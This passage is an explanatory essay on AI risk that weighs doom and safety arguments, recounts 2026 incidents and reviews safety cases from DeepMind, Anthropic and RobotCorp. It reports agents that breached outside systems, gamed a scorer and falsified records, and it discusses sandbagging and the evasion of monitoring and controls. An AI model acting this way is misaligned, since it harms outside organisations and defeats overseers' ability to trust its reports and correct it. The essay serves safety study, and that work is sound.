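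People who expect doom have a simple answer to the charge that nobody can test their theory. They can compare the dispute to two people watching a fire spread through a room with a dog in it. Both expect the room to get hotter and brighter, but one expects the dog to die and the other expects the fire to stop just short of it. The first person's theory has passed many tests against the view that the fire would go out. But until the fire gets near the dog, nothing they see can test one theory against the other. If that makes the prediction that the dog will die untested, the prediction that it will be fine is untested too.

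Others deny that the situation is always this symmetrical. In a forum exchange about such forecasts, one participant compares three theories. The first implies that the sky is green, the second that it is not, and the third allows either. We can refute one of the first two by looking up, but no colour of sky would refute the third. On this view, a theory of doom that fits both friendly and hostile chatbots is like the third.

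Evidence can count against a vague theory without refuting it. Suppose the third theory gives a 50% chance that the sky is green and a 50% chance that it is blue, while a rival theory gives a 100% chance that it is blue. If we then see a blue sky, the odds of the vague theory relative to its rival fall by half, because it gave blue only half the probability that the rival did.

How much the good behaviour we have seen so far should change the probability of doom depends on how likely the theory of doom made that behaviour. Suppose we start with even odds between doom and a rival theory, and the behaviour had a 95% chance under the rival. If it had an 80% chance under the theory of doom, the probability of doom falls only to about 46%. If it had a 20% chance, the probability falls to about 17%. The founders say the theory would most naturally predict AI systems caught plotting, which suggests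 a figure like 20%. Yudkowsky and Soares think training would produce a friendly manner under either theory, which suggests a figure like 80% or more.

Choosing the figure afterwards can't settle this fairly. The founders complain, with some justification, that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't predict how easily developers could make language models behave in a friendly way, and then held that their theory had been compatible with it. Critics in the forum discussions add that anyone who understands AI well enough to be 99% sure of doom ought to be able to predict something unusual before it happens. The usual reply is that an end point can be easier to predict than the path to it, just as it's easier to predict that a cup of coffee will be at room temperature tomorrow than how its steam will curl. That's true, but we trust the prediction about coffee because we have seen many cups cool, and nobody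 has seen what happens after people build a superintelligence.

Some theories also predict that a danger will appear only in very capable systems. Another commenter on *unfalsifiable stories of doom* imagines a strategy for deceiving the people training an AI that is too hard for current models to use. If current models don't use it, that is no evidence that later ones won't. A theory can legitimately make predictions that today's models can't test, as long as its supporters say in advance what abilities they expect a system to need before the danger appears. If they raise that requirement each time a model meets it without incident, the founders' complaint is fair.

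*Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a response to the founders' essay, takes a middle position. It accepts that arguments for a high risk are unfalsifiable and have little empirical support, but adds that this doesn't make them wrong. People's estimates of the risk then depend largely on how likely they initially thought doom was, and on whether they give more weight to theory or to observation.

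### Making AI safe by trial and error

The founders also have a positive argument. Engineers made cars, planes and electricity safer by releasing successive versions, watching what went wrong and fixing it. The founders say that OpenAI did the same with its language models, which became much more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5 without anyone first having to solve alignment in general.

Yudkowsky and Soares think this method fails at the point that matters most. Before that point, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, and after it, an attempt to kill everyone would succeed. Engineers can test their ideas only before that point, but the ideas have to work on the first try after it. The founders see no reason to expect such a sharp line. Microsoft, for instance, would be hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world. The founders expect AI systems to spend a long time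 in that middle range, where people can still notice and correct problems.

Gradual progress gives people more chances to learn, but a system's behaviour might change suddenly even if its abilities grow slowly. A dishonest treasurer can look after the petty cash properly for years while waiting for access to the main account. Auditors who check the petty cash every month will keep improving their methods but never learn whether the treasurer can be trusted with the main account. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about enslaved dragons, which roast their owners once they are grown, however slowly they grew up. The founders dismiss this because dragons don't exist, but that objection doesn't apply to dishonest treasurers.

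But the treasurer has to be patient and want something beyond the current task. Whether AI systems are like that is partly an empirical question. The method also works only if people notice failures, survive them and fix their causes. The events of July 2026 provide some evidence about all these conditions.

### The July 2026 incidents

On 8 July, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of AI agents on a test of cybersecurity skills called ExploitGym. It meant to isolate the agents from each other, and it had unintentionally given some of them impossible tasks. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and broke into its systems. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya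 Cotra work at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The agents had already found a general way to produce the answers to the test, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. Many people at first assumed that the agents were after the answers, and Cotra (2026) writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she did too. Agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined in anyway.

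On 30 July, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed incidents of its own in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed, a Claude model had broken into the systems of a real organisation. Three organisations were affected. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with an outside partner, they did have access. One of the models, Mythos 5, reasoned that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the machines was in 2026. Anthropic found no evidence that any of the models was pursuing a goal of its own.

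### What each side had predicted

Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* calls OpenAI's case a textbook example of what misalignment theorists had predicted. They had argued that once companies trained language models to succeed at long tasks, the models would pursue success in ways nobody intended. The post predates the investigators' report and assumes that the agents were trying to get the answers, but its argument holds equally if they were trying to fool the scorer.

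However, the Mechanize founders could also claim to have predicted it. Eight months earlier, *unfalsifiable stories of doom* had listed reward hacking, where a system gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend, among the most plausible future risks. The idea long predates this dispute. In 1998, researchers rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but forgot to penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles and kept collecting the reward. Both sides expected AI systems to cheat, so the cheating is little evidence for one theory over the other.

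The scale of the attack is harder to reconcile with the founders' description of harmful behaviour as rare. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing, and over 90% of them quickly joined it. This wasn't a fair sample of AI behaviour, since many of the agents had impossible tasks and were already looking for ways to cheat, but what they did goes far beyond an occasional bad reply. The attack also gives some support to a modest form of instrumental convergence, because most of these agents needed only a passing score on a test and broke into another company to get it.

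The apparent motive fits the founders' view better. The agents were trying to pass, and they showed no sign of seeking power for its own sake or planning to kill anyone. They did try to falsify records of their actions, but in the cases the investigators saw, they did so to deceive the automated scorer, not people. A patient schemer would have avoided such a conspicuous attack because it could only make people more careful. This is evidence against treating these agents as dishonest treasurers, though a schemer that did wait would have left no trace in this record.

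One finding doesn't fit either theory well. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, and Cotra writes that agents were often eager to help their "peers" when doing so didn't improve their own score. They may have been imitating human teamwork, or training may have given them some wider aim. If training did give them a wider aim, future groups of agents could have aims that extend well beyond a test.

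Cotra says that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She is well informed, but nobody has defined a scale for measuring how close an incident is to takeover. She also expects that within six months, leading AI agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, a more specific forecast that is easier to test.

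People can infer too much danger or too much safety from an incident. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* quotes Buck Shlegeris warning against concluding that alignment training doesn't work. He suspects that OpenAI hadn't given any to some of the models involved, and when he wrote, OpenAI hadn't said whether it had. The same post criticises the economist Tyler Cowen for drawing reassurance from how mild the incident was. If forecasters warn of a hurricane and the first cloud brings only light rain, the rain confirms that the hurricane is real but doesn't show that it will be gentle.

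### Did trial and error work?

People survived the failures and responded to them. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and announced stricter alignment requirements, better-isolated test environments and more monitoring of its models' reasoning. The founders would have expected roughly this.

The failures took longer to notice. Astral Codex Ten points out that Hugging Face reported the break-in on 16 July, and that OpenAI seems to have realised only several days later that its own agents were responsible. Anthropic's earliest incident dated from April, but Anthropic didn't find any of its incidents until late July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. It had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected anything. These agents weren't trying very hard to hide from people, so agents that do try could stay hidden for longer.

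It's also unclear whether the planned fixes would address the cause of the behaviour. In The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR asks this, as well as whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether it emerged suddenly. Better isolation would help even if nobody finds the answers, but mainly by making it harder for agents to do what they would otherwise still do. Developers had known about cheating for years, and from the start of 2026 to July the known cases went from single agents tampering with their own tests to hundreds working together.

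The most encouraging evidence comes from Anthropic's comparison of its three models. The oldest recognised that it had reached a real company and carried on. Mythos 5 reasoned itself out of the correct conclusion. The newest stopped by itself once it concluded that its target was real, but it had already broken in. The founders would predict this trend, but Anthropic warns that the comparison was not controlled and that it would need more tests to be confident.

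### Safety claims about systems nobody has built

If a theory of doom needs evidence before we accept it, so does a theory of safety. The founders don't always apply this standard. They write that the most plausible future risks are the ones with direct precedents in existing systems, which is a forecast about systems that don't exist yet. It assumes that future systems will resemble present ones in the ways that matter.

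Observation works well for measuring how often a known system fails in a known use. Anthropic's review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. That rate applies only to the models and tests reviewed, and four of the six runs came from a single badly configured test. The rate doesn't set an upper limit for a model with new abilities, or for the same models in a different job.

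The physicists could extend their measurements to a bomb that nobody had built because they knew which quantities mattered and how to calculate with them. Observations of today's AI models could similarly support safety claims about much more capable ones if researchers had a theory of how goals and behaviour change as systems become more capable. The empirical position would then also depend on theory, though on a better-tested one.

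Without such a theory, people can still extend the record a little at a time. Suppose there is a 95% chance that a good safety record carries over from one generation of models to the next. Someone who has just observed a safe model can be fairly confident about its successor, but the chance that the record carries over ten times in a row is only about 60%. Developers can do better by observing each generation before they build the next, as the founders recommend. Each set of observations then supports a claim about one more generation, in uses similar to those already seen, provided that the new model isn't the first with a reason to behave differently.

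## The view that safety can be argued for one system at a time

Safety engineers in other industries already make claims about one system at a time. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point out that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, the structured arguments on which the fifth position relies. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, want developers of the most capable AI systems to be able to explain in a similar way why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that it doesn't pose an unacceptable risk.

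A typical conclusion would be that the chance of a particular system causing a specified harm in a specified use over the next three months is below 1 in 10,000. This is much weaker than "advanced AI is safe". It covers one system and only the situations that can arise in one use, it allows a small chance of harm, and it expires. People who hold this fifth position accept these limits because each one removes something nobody knows how to prove.

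### The parts of a safety case

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) wrote a practice case for a fictional company, RobotCorp, in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. RobotCorp makes robots that share a workspace with people, for example in car factories. Its chief executive wants the programmers to use a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5.

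The case's top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm, defined as a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. The agent's stated use is limited to writing code for the robots with a particular version of the model, particular software around it and particular permissions. If RobotCorp changes any of these, the agent may propose code but can't merge it into the product until it has passed its tests again. The claim covers three months of the agent's work, though the harm could come at any time in the life of a robot that runs the code.

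The top claim is supported by sub-claims that together should imply it, and the sub-claims are supported by evidence. One sub-claim is that several automated tools check the agent's code and don't all miss the same faults. The evidence for this would come from measuring how often they miss the same ones. A defeater is a specific reason for doubting one step. Here, it is that RobotCorp's only basis for assuming the tools differ may be that it picked them to be different. If they all miss the same faults, together they catch no more than one tool would.

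The writers of a safety case are supposed to look for defeaters themselves. They can answer a defeater with more evidence, change the claim so that the defeater no longer applies, or accept the remaining risk and explain why. Barrett and colleagues list 18 defeaters in their main table and had dealt with only one. A mathematical guarantee also depends on doubtful assumptions, but its bridging assumptions lie outside the proof. A safety case includes such assumptions as steps in the argument, so critics can attack them one at a time.

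### Where 1 in 40,000 comes from

The RobotCorp case also contains the more striking claim that the agent will cause unacceptable harm by scheming with a probability below 1 in 40,000. Scheming here means covertly pursuing an aim that RobotCorp didn't intend. The team reached this number by division. They split the 1 in 10,000 equally between harm that involves human malice and harm that doesn't, and then split the second half equally between mistakes and scheming:

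1/10,000 = 1/20,000 (malice) + 1/40,000 (mistakes) + 1/40,000 (scheming)

The number is therefore an allowance, like the weight an aircraft designer allots to the seats before they are built. Nobody measured how often coding agents scheme or derived the 1 in 10,000, and the team lists the missing derivation among its defeaters. One member, playing the decision-maker, recorded understanding the derivation "not at all" and noted that the decision depended on it. The evidence for the new code checks is still "to be gathered". Barrett and colleagues don't claim that the agent is safe. During the exercise they changed the decision from whether to deploy it to whether to pay for building the controls and collecting the evidence.

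The team hasn't finished dividing the risk allowance. A scheming agent could do harm through the robots' code or by acting directly on RobotCorp's systems, such as its finances. The case sets the limit for the first route at the full 1 in 40,000, which leaves nothing for the second. A harder problem is U, the risk from pathways that nobody has listed. The top claim assumes that RobotCorp has identified all the remaining risks, but employees who work with the agent for months may change their behaviour in ways nobody can foresee. The team rated this defeater as severe and judged that neither more evidence nor better arguments could remove it.

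Engineers can still use an allowance to work out how good the controls must be. Suppose the agent attempts one act of sabotage in the three months. If the code checks miss 1 attempt in 200, and the robots' physical limits fail to contain 1 piece of bad code in 200, the probability of harm is 1/200 × 1/200, or 1 in 40,000, provided the two failures are independent. If the code reviewers and the hardware designers share a misunderstanding about how the robots move, and it defeats both layers one time in 1,000, the risk is at least 40 times the allowance. A hundred independent attempts would bring the risk to about 1 in 400, unless RobotCorp suspends the agent the first time it catches one, as the case requires.

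### One system and a whole kind of system

Barrett and colleagues distinguish four situations by what people can check. In the first, the system exists and engineers can test it directly within known limits. In the second, it exists but nobody can test it exhaustively. In the third, it doesn't exist yet but is of a known kind, so engineers rely on its predecessors, its components and established theory. In the fourth, nothing like it has ever existed. Barrett and colleagues put the RobotCorp case in the third situation, where licensing authorities routinely make decisions, and the superintelligence of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in the fourth.

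They also sketched that book's argument in the format of a safety case, with a danger claim at the top. The format worked, but they suspected that nobody could completely dismiss all the significant defeaters and so finish the case with a statement of confidence. They didn't attempt the opposite case, that superintelligence in general would be safe. It would have the same problem, because it also concerns systems with no predecessors and no mature theory.

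Arguing about one system at a time avoids this trouble, but it doesn't address Nielsen's worry about the systems that other groups build.

### DeepMind's inability argument

Google DeepMind published a safety case in 2025 for a real model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in use inside the company. It is an inability argument, which means that it tries to show that the model lacks the abilities it would need to cause serious harm. In outline it has three steps:

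1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need both the stealth of a top human and a basic level of situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't have both.
3. So Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by scheming.

If the first two steps are true, the third follows whatever the model's goals are, so DeepMind doesn't have to show that the model is aligned, which would be harder. The argument would also limit U for this kind of harm, because a scheming pathway that nobody has thought of would require the same two abilities.

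DeepMind supports the first half of step 1 with a comparison to employees. Oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over their employers, so a model under comparable oversight would need comparable skill at concealment. The second half concerns situational awareness, which includes a model's ability to identify what kind of system it is and how people are using and watching it, and to use that information. DeepMind cites what it calls expert consensus that a misaligned model would need at least a basic level of this awareness. Step 2 relies on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. DeepMind concluded from the results that the models were "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm by scheming.

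The argument depends heavily on the claim in step 1 that severe harm requires both stealth and awareness. Suppose that after the tests there is still a 10% chance that the model has enough stealth and an independent 10% chance that it has enough awareness. The chance that it has both is then only 1%. But if either ability alone were enough for severe harm, the relevant figure would be the chance that it has at least one, which is 1 − 0.9², or 19%.

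The 1% also depends on the tests failing for unrelated reasons. If the stealth tests were wrong, the most likely explanation might be that the model recognised that it was being tested and deliberately did badly. It would then probably have done badly on the awareness tests too, so the chance that it has both abilities could be close to 10%.

### What the reviewers found

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Stephen Barrett and colleagues (2026) examined DeepMind's argument step by step. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, with little input from DeepMind. They set out to show that the model was not safe to deploy, to counter developers' tendency to believe their own cases. They also praised DeepMind for setting out its argument unusually clearly, admitting some of the argument's weaknesses, and publishing its tests.

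One of the reviewers' main objections was to a premise behind step 1, that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. DeepMind describes its evidence for this as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short paragraph comparing AI systems with employees. They gave two counterexamples. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with losses estimated at $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, someone had access to an important system and the ordinary checks failed, with no stealth required.

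CrowdStrike is a good counterexample to the premise as DeepMind worded it, but Knight Capital is a weaker one. DeepMind never defined severe harm, so the reviewers chose their own threshold of more than $1 billion, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident, and Knight Capital lost less than half of the $1 billion. Both events were also accidents, while step 1 is about scheming. A saboteur could still make a change that looks like an accident, and CrowdStrike's update shows that such a change can get through. Société Générale, a French bank that the reviewers mention only in an appendix, is a better example than either. In 2008 a fairly junior trader there deliberately hid his bets, and the bank lost about €4.9 billion.

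The reviewers also doubt that severe harm requires both abilities. A stealthy model with little awareness might learn what it needs to know from the instructions people give it, and an aware model with little stealth might persuade staff to relax their oversight. The reviewers recommend that DeepMind show that the model lacks both abilities. In the example above, this requirement would raise the remaining doubt from 1% to 19%.

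Some pathways may require neither stealth nor awareness. The reviewers describe a researcher who tests an agent in an environment that mistakenly has unrestricted internet access. To do serious damage, the agent would need to be good at hacking and long-term planning, while stealth and awareness would only help. Three months after the review, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed break-ins that had begun in much the same way.

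The scope of the case is also unclear. "Internal deployment" could mean deployment within DeepMind or within all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services that billions of people rely on. The reviewers couldn't determine whether DeepMind had used the case to make any decisions or meant it only as research.

On step 2, the reviewers count only about three distinct awareness tests, because nine of the eleven check for essentially the same ability. Of the five stealth tests, they think two give real support to DeepMind's claim and two count weakly against it. In one of the two that count against it, models swayed people's decisions between 35% and 56% of the time without being detected. The tests also mostly examined the model by itself, while a deployed model may have tools, a memory and other software that supply what it lacks. And DeepMind did nothing to rule out deliberate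 underperformance, though it had listed this as a defeater.

The reviewers judged how strongly the tests support four claims about Gemini 2.5 Pro, two narrow and two broad:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| It doesn't reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks | Moderate |
| It lacks the stealth that would matter in real use | Weak |
| It doesn't reliably show the aware behaviour that the tests measure | Moderate |
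| It lacks the situational awareness that would matter in real use | Weak |

DeepMind didn't publish likelihood ratios because the probabilities would be highly subjective and the tests overlap. Step 2 requires at least one of the broad claims, but the tests mainly provide evidence about the narrow ones. To get from the narrow claims to a broad one, DeepMind would need to show that a model that fails its tasks would also fail at their real-world equivalents.

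None of this shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous, and the reviewers write that their objections aren't meant to show that severe harm will occur. They also judged the case by the standard of a deployment decision, which DeepMind may never have intended it to meet. They attribute the gaps in the case to the state of the field.

### How developers argue now

Anthropic publishes risk reports that serve much of the same purpose as a safety case. The first, a 2025 pilot, covered sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that the risk was "very low but not negligible" for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, as it would be for later models within a stated scope. METR saw the unredacted report and agreed.

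METR reviewed the 11 February and 3 March versions of Anthropic's similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, again with access to unredacted text. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the second version generally presented the evidence clearly but would benefit from more analysis in places. A reviewer who can see the evidence and get a draft changed has a large advantage over the team that studied DeepMind's case, which had to work out which system and use the case covered.

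METR also reviewed a separate Anthropic argument in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development is very low. METR pointed to its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like one Anthropic had used. It also thought the argument missed a pathway, because AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. Showing that a model can't fully automate the research would not rule this out.

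The review adds that the claim doesn't apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model. A claim about named systems should cover only those systems, but this meant the argument didn't cover the company's most capable model when METR published its review in May 2026.

External review is still partly voluntary. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of the company's August 2026 report but had not done so. He also thinks a month is now a long delay for a report that covers events only up to 15 July. Anthropic disclosed its models' break-ins on 30 July, after that cutoff.

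Outsiders can also write the assessment. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study, covering 16 February to 16 March, of the misalignment risk from AI agents they use internally. The developer then no longer chooses which pathways to discuss, but the assessor still depends on what each company is willing to share.

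Anthropic's risk ratings have begun to change. In the system cards it published with new models in 2026, it rated the risk as "very low" for Claude Opus 5 and "low" for Opus 5.5. This counts in favour of the method, since readers would learn almost nothing from a rating that never changed. But neither rating sets a numerical upper limit, so someone deciding whether to accept the risk can't tell how much it rose. If "very low" means 1 in 10,000 and "low" means 1 in 100, the risk rose a hundredfold. If they mean 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 500, it only doubled.

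In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before frontier training runs. DeepMind's case concerned a finished model, but the July break-ins showed that a model can do damage before its release. A developer can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, so it would have to predict the model's abilities from those of earlier models, as engineers do in the third of Barrett and colleagues' four situations. The case would also have to cover the training run itself, including how well the developer isolates the model, who watches it and what would make them stop the run. If the run produced a model quite unlike its predecessors, the developer would have written the case for the wrong kind of system.

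### Why inability arguments expire

DeepMind meant its safety case to cover the immediate successors of Gemini 2.5 Pro for four months. The external review alone took three months, and it came out almost a year after DeepMind's paper. Faster reviews would help, but inability arguments would still expire, because developers want their models to have the missing abilities. A good assistant has to understand its situation, make plans and work out what other people know and believe, and a scheming model would use the same abilities. The reviewers therefore regard it as a fundamental concern that, until the next assessment, the developer will be working to give its models the abilities its case relies on them lacking.

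The usual remedy is a safety margin. Google's policy sets alert thresholds below the ability levels it considers critical. If a model stays below a threshold, Google assumes that models it develops before the next round of tests won't reach the critical level. Suppose the critical level is 100 on some scale, ability grows by at most 10 points a month, and Google tests every four months. The threshold should then be 60. If progress speeds up to 20 points a month, the threshold has to drop to 20, and a model that scores 50 loses its safety case even though it hasn't changed. A developer therefore needs a forecast of progress as well as a test result, or it has to test more often.

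Tests of stealth also become least reliable just when a model becomes stealthy enough to be dangerous, because the model may then be able to hide that ability from them. The reviewers recommend that a safety case list in advance what would make it invalid, such as a new model version, a jump in test scores or wider use. The list helps with changes people can see, but it can't reveal an ability that a model is hiding.

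Barrett and colleagues think inability arguments will probably stop working for the most capable systems, and point to the stealth and situational awareness of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Two other kinds of argument could replace inability arguments. A control argument claims that people would prevent the harm even if the model tried to cause it, and an alignment argument claims that the model wouldn't try.

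DeepMind's case was already partly a control argument, because step 1 assumes that the company supervises the model at least as well as it supervises its staff. A customer who buys the model doesn't get DeepMind's supervision, so RobotCorp couldn't reuse the case. RobotCorp also needed to rule out losses of $10 million, a hundredth of the reviewers' threshold for DeepMind, so it had to design its own controls.

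In designing those controls, RobotCorp assumes that the agent may write code at least as well as the company's best reviewer, know the whole review process and spread an act of sabotage over many small changes. RobotCorp blocks any code that doesn't correspond to an approved request. It checks changes with tools that the agent can't alter, and it also examines the changes together, in case several that look harmless add up to something harmful. Two people review anything relevant to safety, at first without seeing the agent's explanation. The robots also have physical limits that no software can override.

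To find out how well the code checks work, engineers would plant their own sabotage and measure how much of it the checks catch. This has a big advantage over DeepMind's tests because it measures the controls instead of the model, so a model can't improve the result by concealing its abilities. But the planted sabotage has to be as good as anything the agent could devise, and this gets harder once agents are better programmers than the people testing the controls. There is also no record of how well it works to check many small changes together, because this check has no standard precedent. RobotCorp would have to keep the agent away from the checking tools, since an agent that helps write them could also weaken them.

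Control also suits some uses better than others. A steel stop can prevent a robot arm from swinging too far, however bad its code is. No equivalent physical limit exists for an agent that gives a government strategic advice, or for one that designs the next generation of models.

An alignment argument could cover all these uses, since it wouldn't depend on the controls around the model. Barrett and colleagues know of no published safety case of this kind. To write one, a developer would need evidence about a model's aims that a scheming model couldn't fake, or a well-tested theory of which aims a given kind of training produces. Bengio and colleagues' honest Predictor is an attempt at the second, but nobody has yet measured the two numbers its safety depends on.

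## What follows when an argument for danger fails or a test finds nothing

When nobody can prove that a system is safe, people are often reassured by a flaw in the argument for danger or by tests that found nothing. Either can be evidence of safety, but how strong it is depends on the probability, seldom stated, that the argument or test would have revealed the danger if it were there.

### When a theory finds no danger

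Suppose a group of researchers spends several years on a theory of AI risk. Before they start, we put the chance that the danger is real at 20%. If it is real, their theory has a 70% chance of yielding a sound argument for it. If it isn't, there is still a 20% chance that they will produce a mistaken argument that passes scrutiny. (These numbers, like all the probabilities below that have no named source, are only illustrative.)

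The group ends up with no argument that passes scrutiny. By Bayes' rule,

P(danger, given failure) = (0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 8.6%

The failure has cut the probability by more than half. The size of the drop depends on how likely the theory was to find a real danger. If that chance had been only 30%, the same calculation, with 0.7 in place of 0.3, would give about 17.9%, and years of work without a result would have lowered the probability by only two percentage points.

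A theory with little power to detect danger can still deserve attention when it succeeds. Suppose the group requires rigorous proofs, and so accepts a mistaken argument only 1% of the time but finds a real danger only 30% of the time. Success would raise the probability of danger from 20% to 88%, while failure would lower it only to 15%. Strict standards make a theory's positive results more trustworthy, but if they also make real dangers harder to prove, failure is less reassuring.

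Sceptics may point out that many arguments for danger have failed, but how much this lowers the probability of danger depends on how independent the arguments were. Suppose ten independent theories each had a 30% chance of identifying a danger if it was real, and a 20% chance of producing a convincing but mistaken argument if it wasn't. If all ten failed, the probability of danger would fall from 20% to about 6%. But theories of AI risk share assumptions and often authors. If all ten failed because the same piece of mathematics was missing, the last nine failures would add very little evidence to the first.

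Judging that an argument has failed also takes some care. Turner and colleagues' first theorem about power-seeking covered only optimal agents, which looked like a serious gap, but later work closed it. Finding a gap shows that the argument doesn't work yet, which is much weaker evidence than a proof that no argument of that kind could work.

### Pathways and survival stories

Suppose there are five independent pathways to catastrophe, each with a 4% chance of occurring. The chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.96^5, or about 18.5%. Completely refuting one pathway lowers this to 1 − 0.96^4, or about 15.1%. In forum discussions, people have compared this to checking ten lines of a 1,000-line program. If we initially put the chance that the program has a single bug at 50%, finding no bug in those ten lines would lower it to about 49.7%.

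A critic can do much better by attacking a requirement that the pathways share. If all five need a system with long-term goals of its own, and the critic shows that training doesn't produce such systems, all five are ruled out.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, approach the question from the other end. They ask how humanity could survive the next few thousand years with AI, and they describe four barriers, any one of which would be enough:

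1. Technical plateau: scientific obstacles stop anyone from building extremely powerful AI.
2. Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would lead to it.
3. Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
4. Oversight: people reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Destruction here includes near-extinction and a future in which people can no longer make meaningful choices. It happens only if all four barriers fail, so its probability is the product of the four chances of failure, each given that the earlier barriers have failed. Cappelen and colleagues work this out for several imaginary people, who give the barriers different chances of holding:

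| Outlook | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

They reject the strong optimist's numbers because they think each barrier faces a serious challenge. Heavy investment and rapid progress are evidence against a technical plateau, and millions of human-level systems in charge of the economy and weapons could be dangerous even without superintelligence. A ban would have to last for thousands of years, even though any country that broke it could gain a large advantage. Alignment has to survive competition for resources, and people's plans to control AI systems give those systems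 another reason for conflict. Oversight has to become more reliable as AI becomes more powerful, but people may not be able to keep improving it.

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the chance of destruction is significant, at least 5% or so. Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance still has a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI to deal with. To keep the chance of destruction to 5%, that person must be at least 75% confident that alignment or oversight would then work. (They also say that giving each barrier between 5% and 25% leads to a chance of destruction between about 24% and 81%. The lower figure should be 32%, since 0.75^4 is about 0.32.)

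In this framing, too, refuting one argument for danger usually changes little. Suppose a critic refutes one of the reasons for expecting alignment to fail. If the moderate optimist then raises the chance that the alignment barrier holds from 50% to 60%, the chance of destruction falls from 6.25% to 5%. If the pessimist raises it from 10% to 20%, the chance of destruction falls from 65.6% to 58.3%. But a proof that just one barrier is certain to hold would bring the chance of destruction to zero. This is consistent with the pathways framing, in which a sceptic has to close every pathway, because a barrier that is certain to hold closes them all.

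Cappelen and colleagues say that their framing shifts the burden of proof onto sceptics, who have to explain how humanity will survive instead of just criticising arguments for danger. Perhaps unexpectedly, the framing can also lower the estimated probability of destruction. Suppose we know so little that we give each barrier a 50% chance of failing and each pathway a 50% chance of leading to destruction. With four barriers, all of which must fail, the probability of destruction is 6.25%, but with four independent pathways it is 93.75%. Splitting the possibilities into eight widens the gap, to 0.4% and 99.6%. Neither way of listing the possibilities adds to what we know, so each probability needs evidence of its own.

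An incomplete list of pathways makes the estimated risk too low, while an incomplete list of survival stories makes it too high. Leonard Dung raised the second problem in a reply to Cappelen and colleagues. He argued that humanity might survive because there are many superhuman AI systems and the aligned ones restrain the others, which doesn't fit neatly under any of the four barriers. Dung therefore thinks their method gives only an upper bound on the risk, and suggests combining it with more direct models that give a lower bound.

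In their response, Cappelen and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that they have overestimated the risk by much. They compare estimating the risk to predicting whether a friend will come to a party by listing reasons the friend might stay away, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter. The list may be incomplete, but it would be odd if the friend stayed away for a reason nobody had thought of. However, we trust that list because we have seen many people miss parties, whereas nobody has seen a civilisation survive superintelligence. It is therefore harder to know how much a list of ways to survive leaves out.

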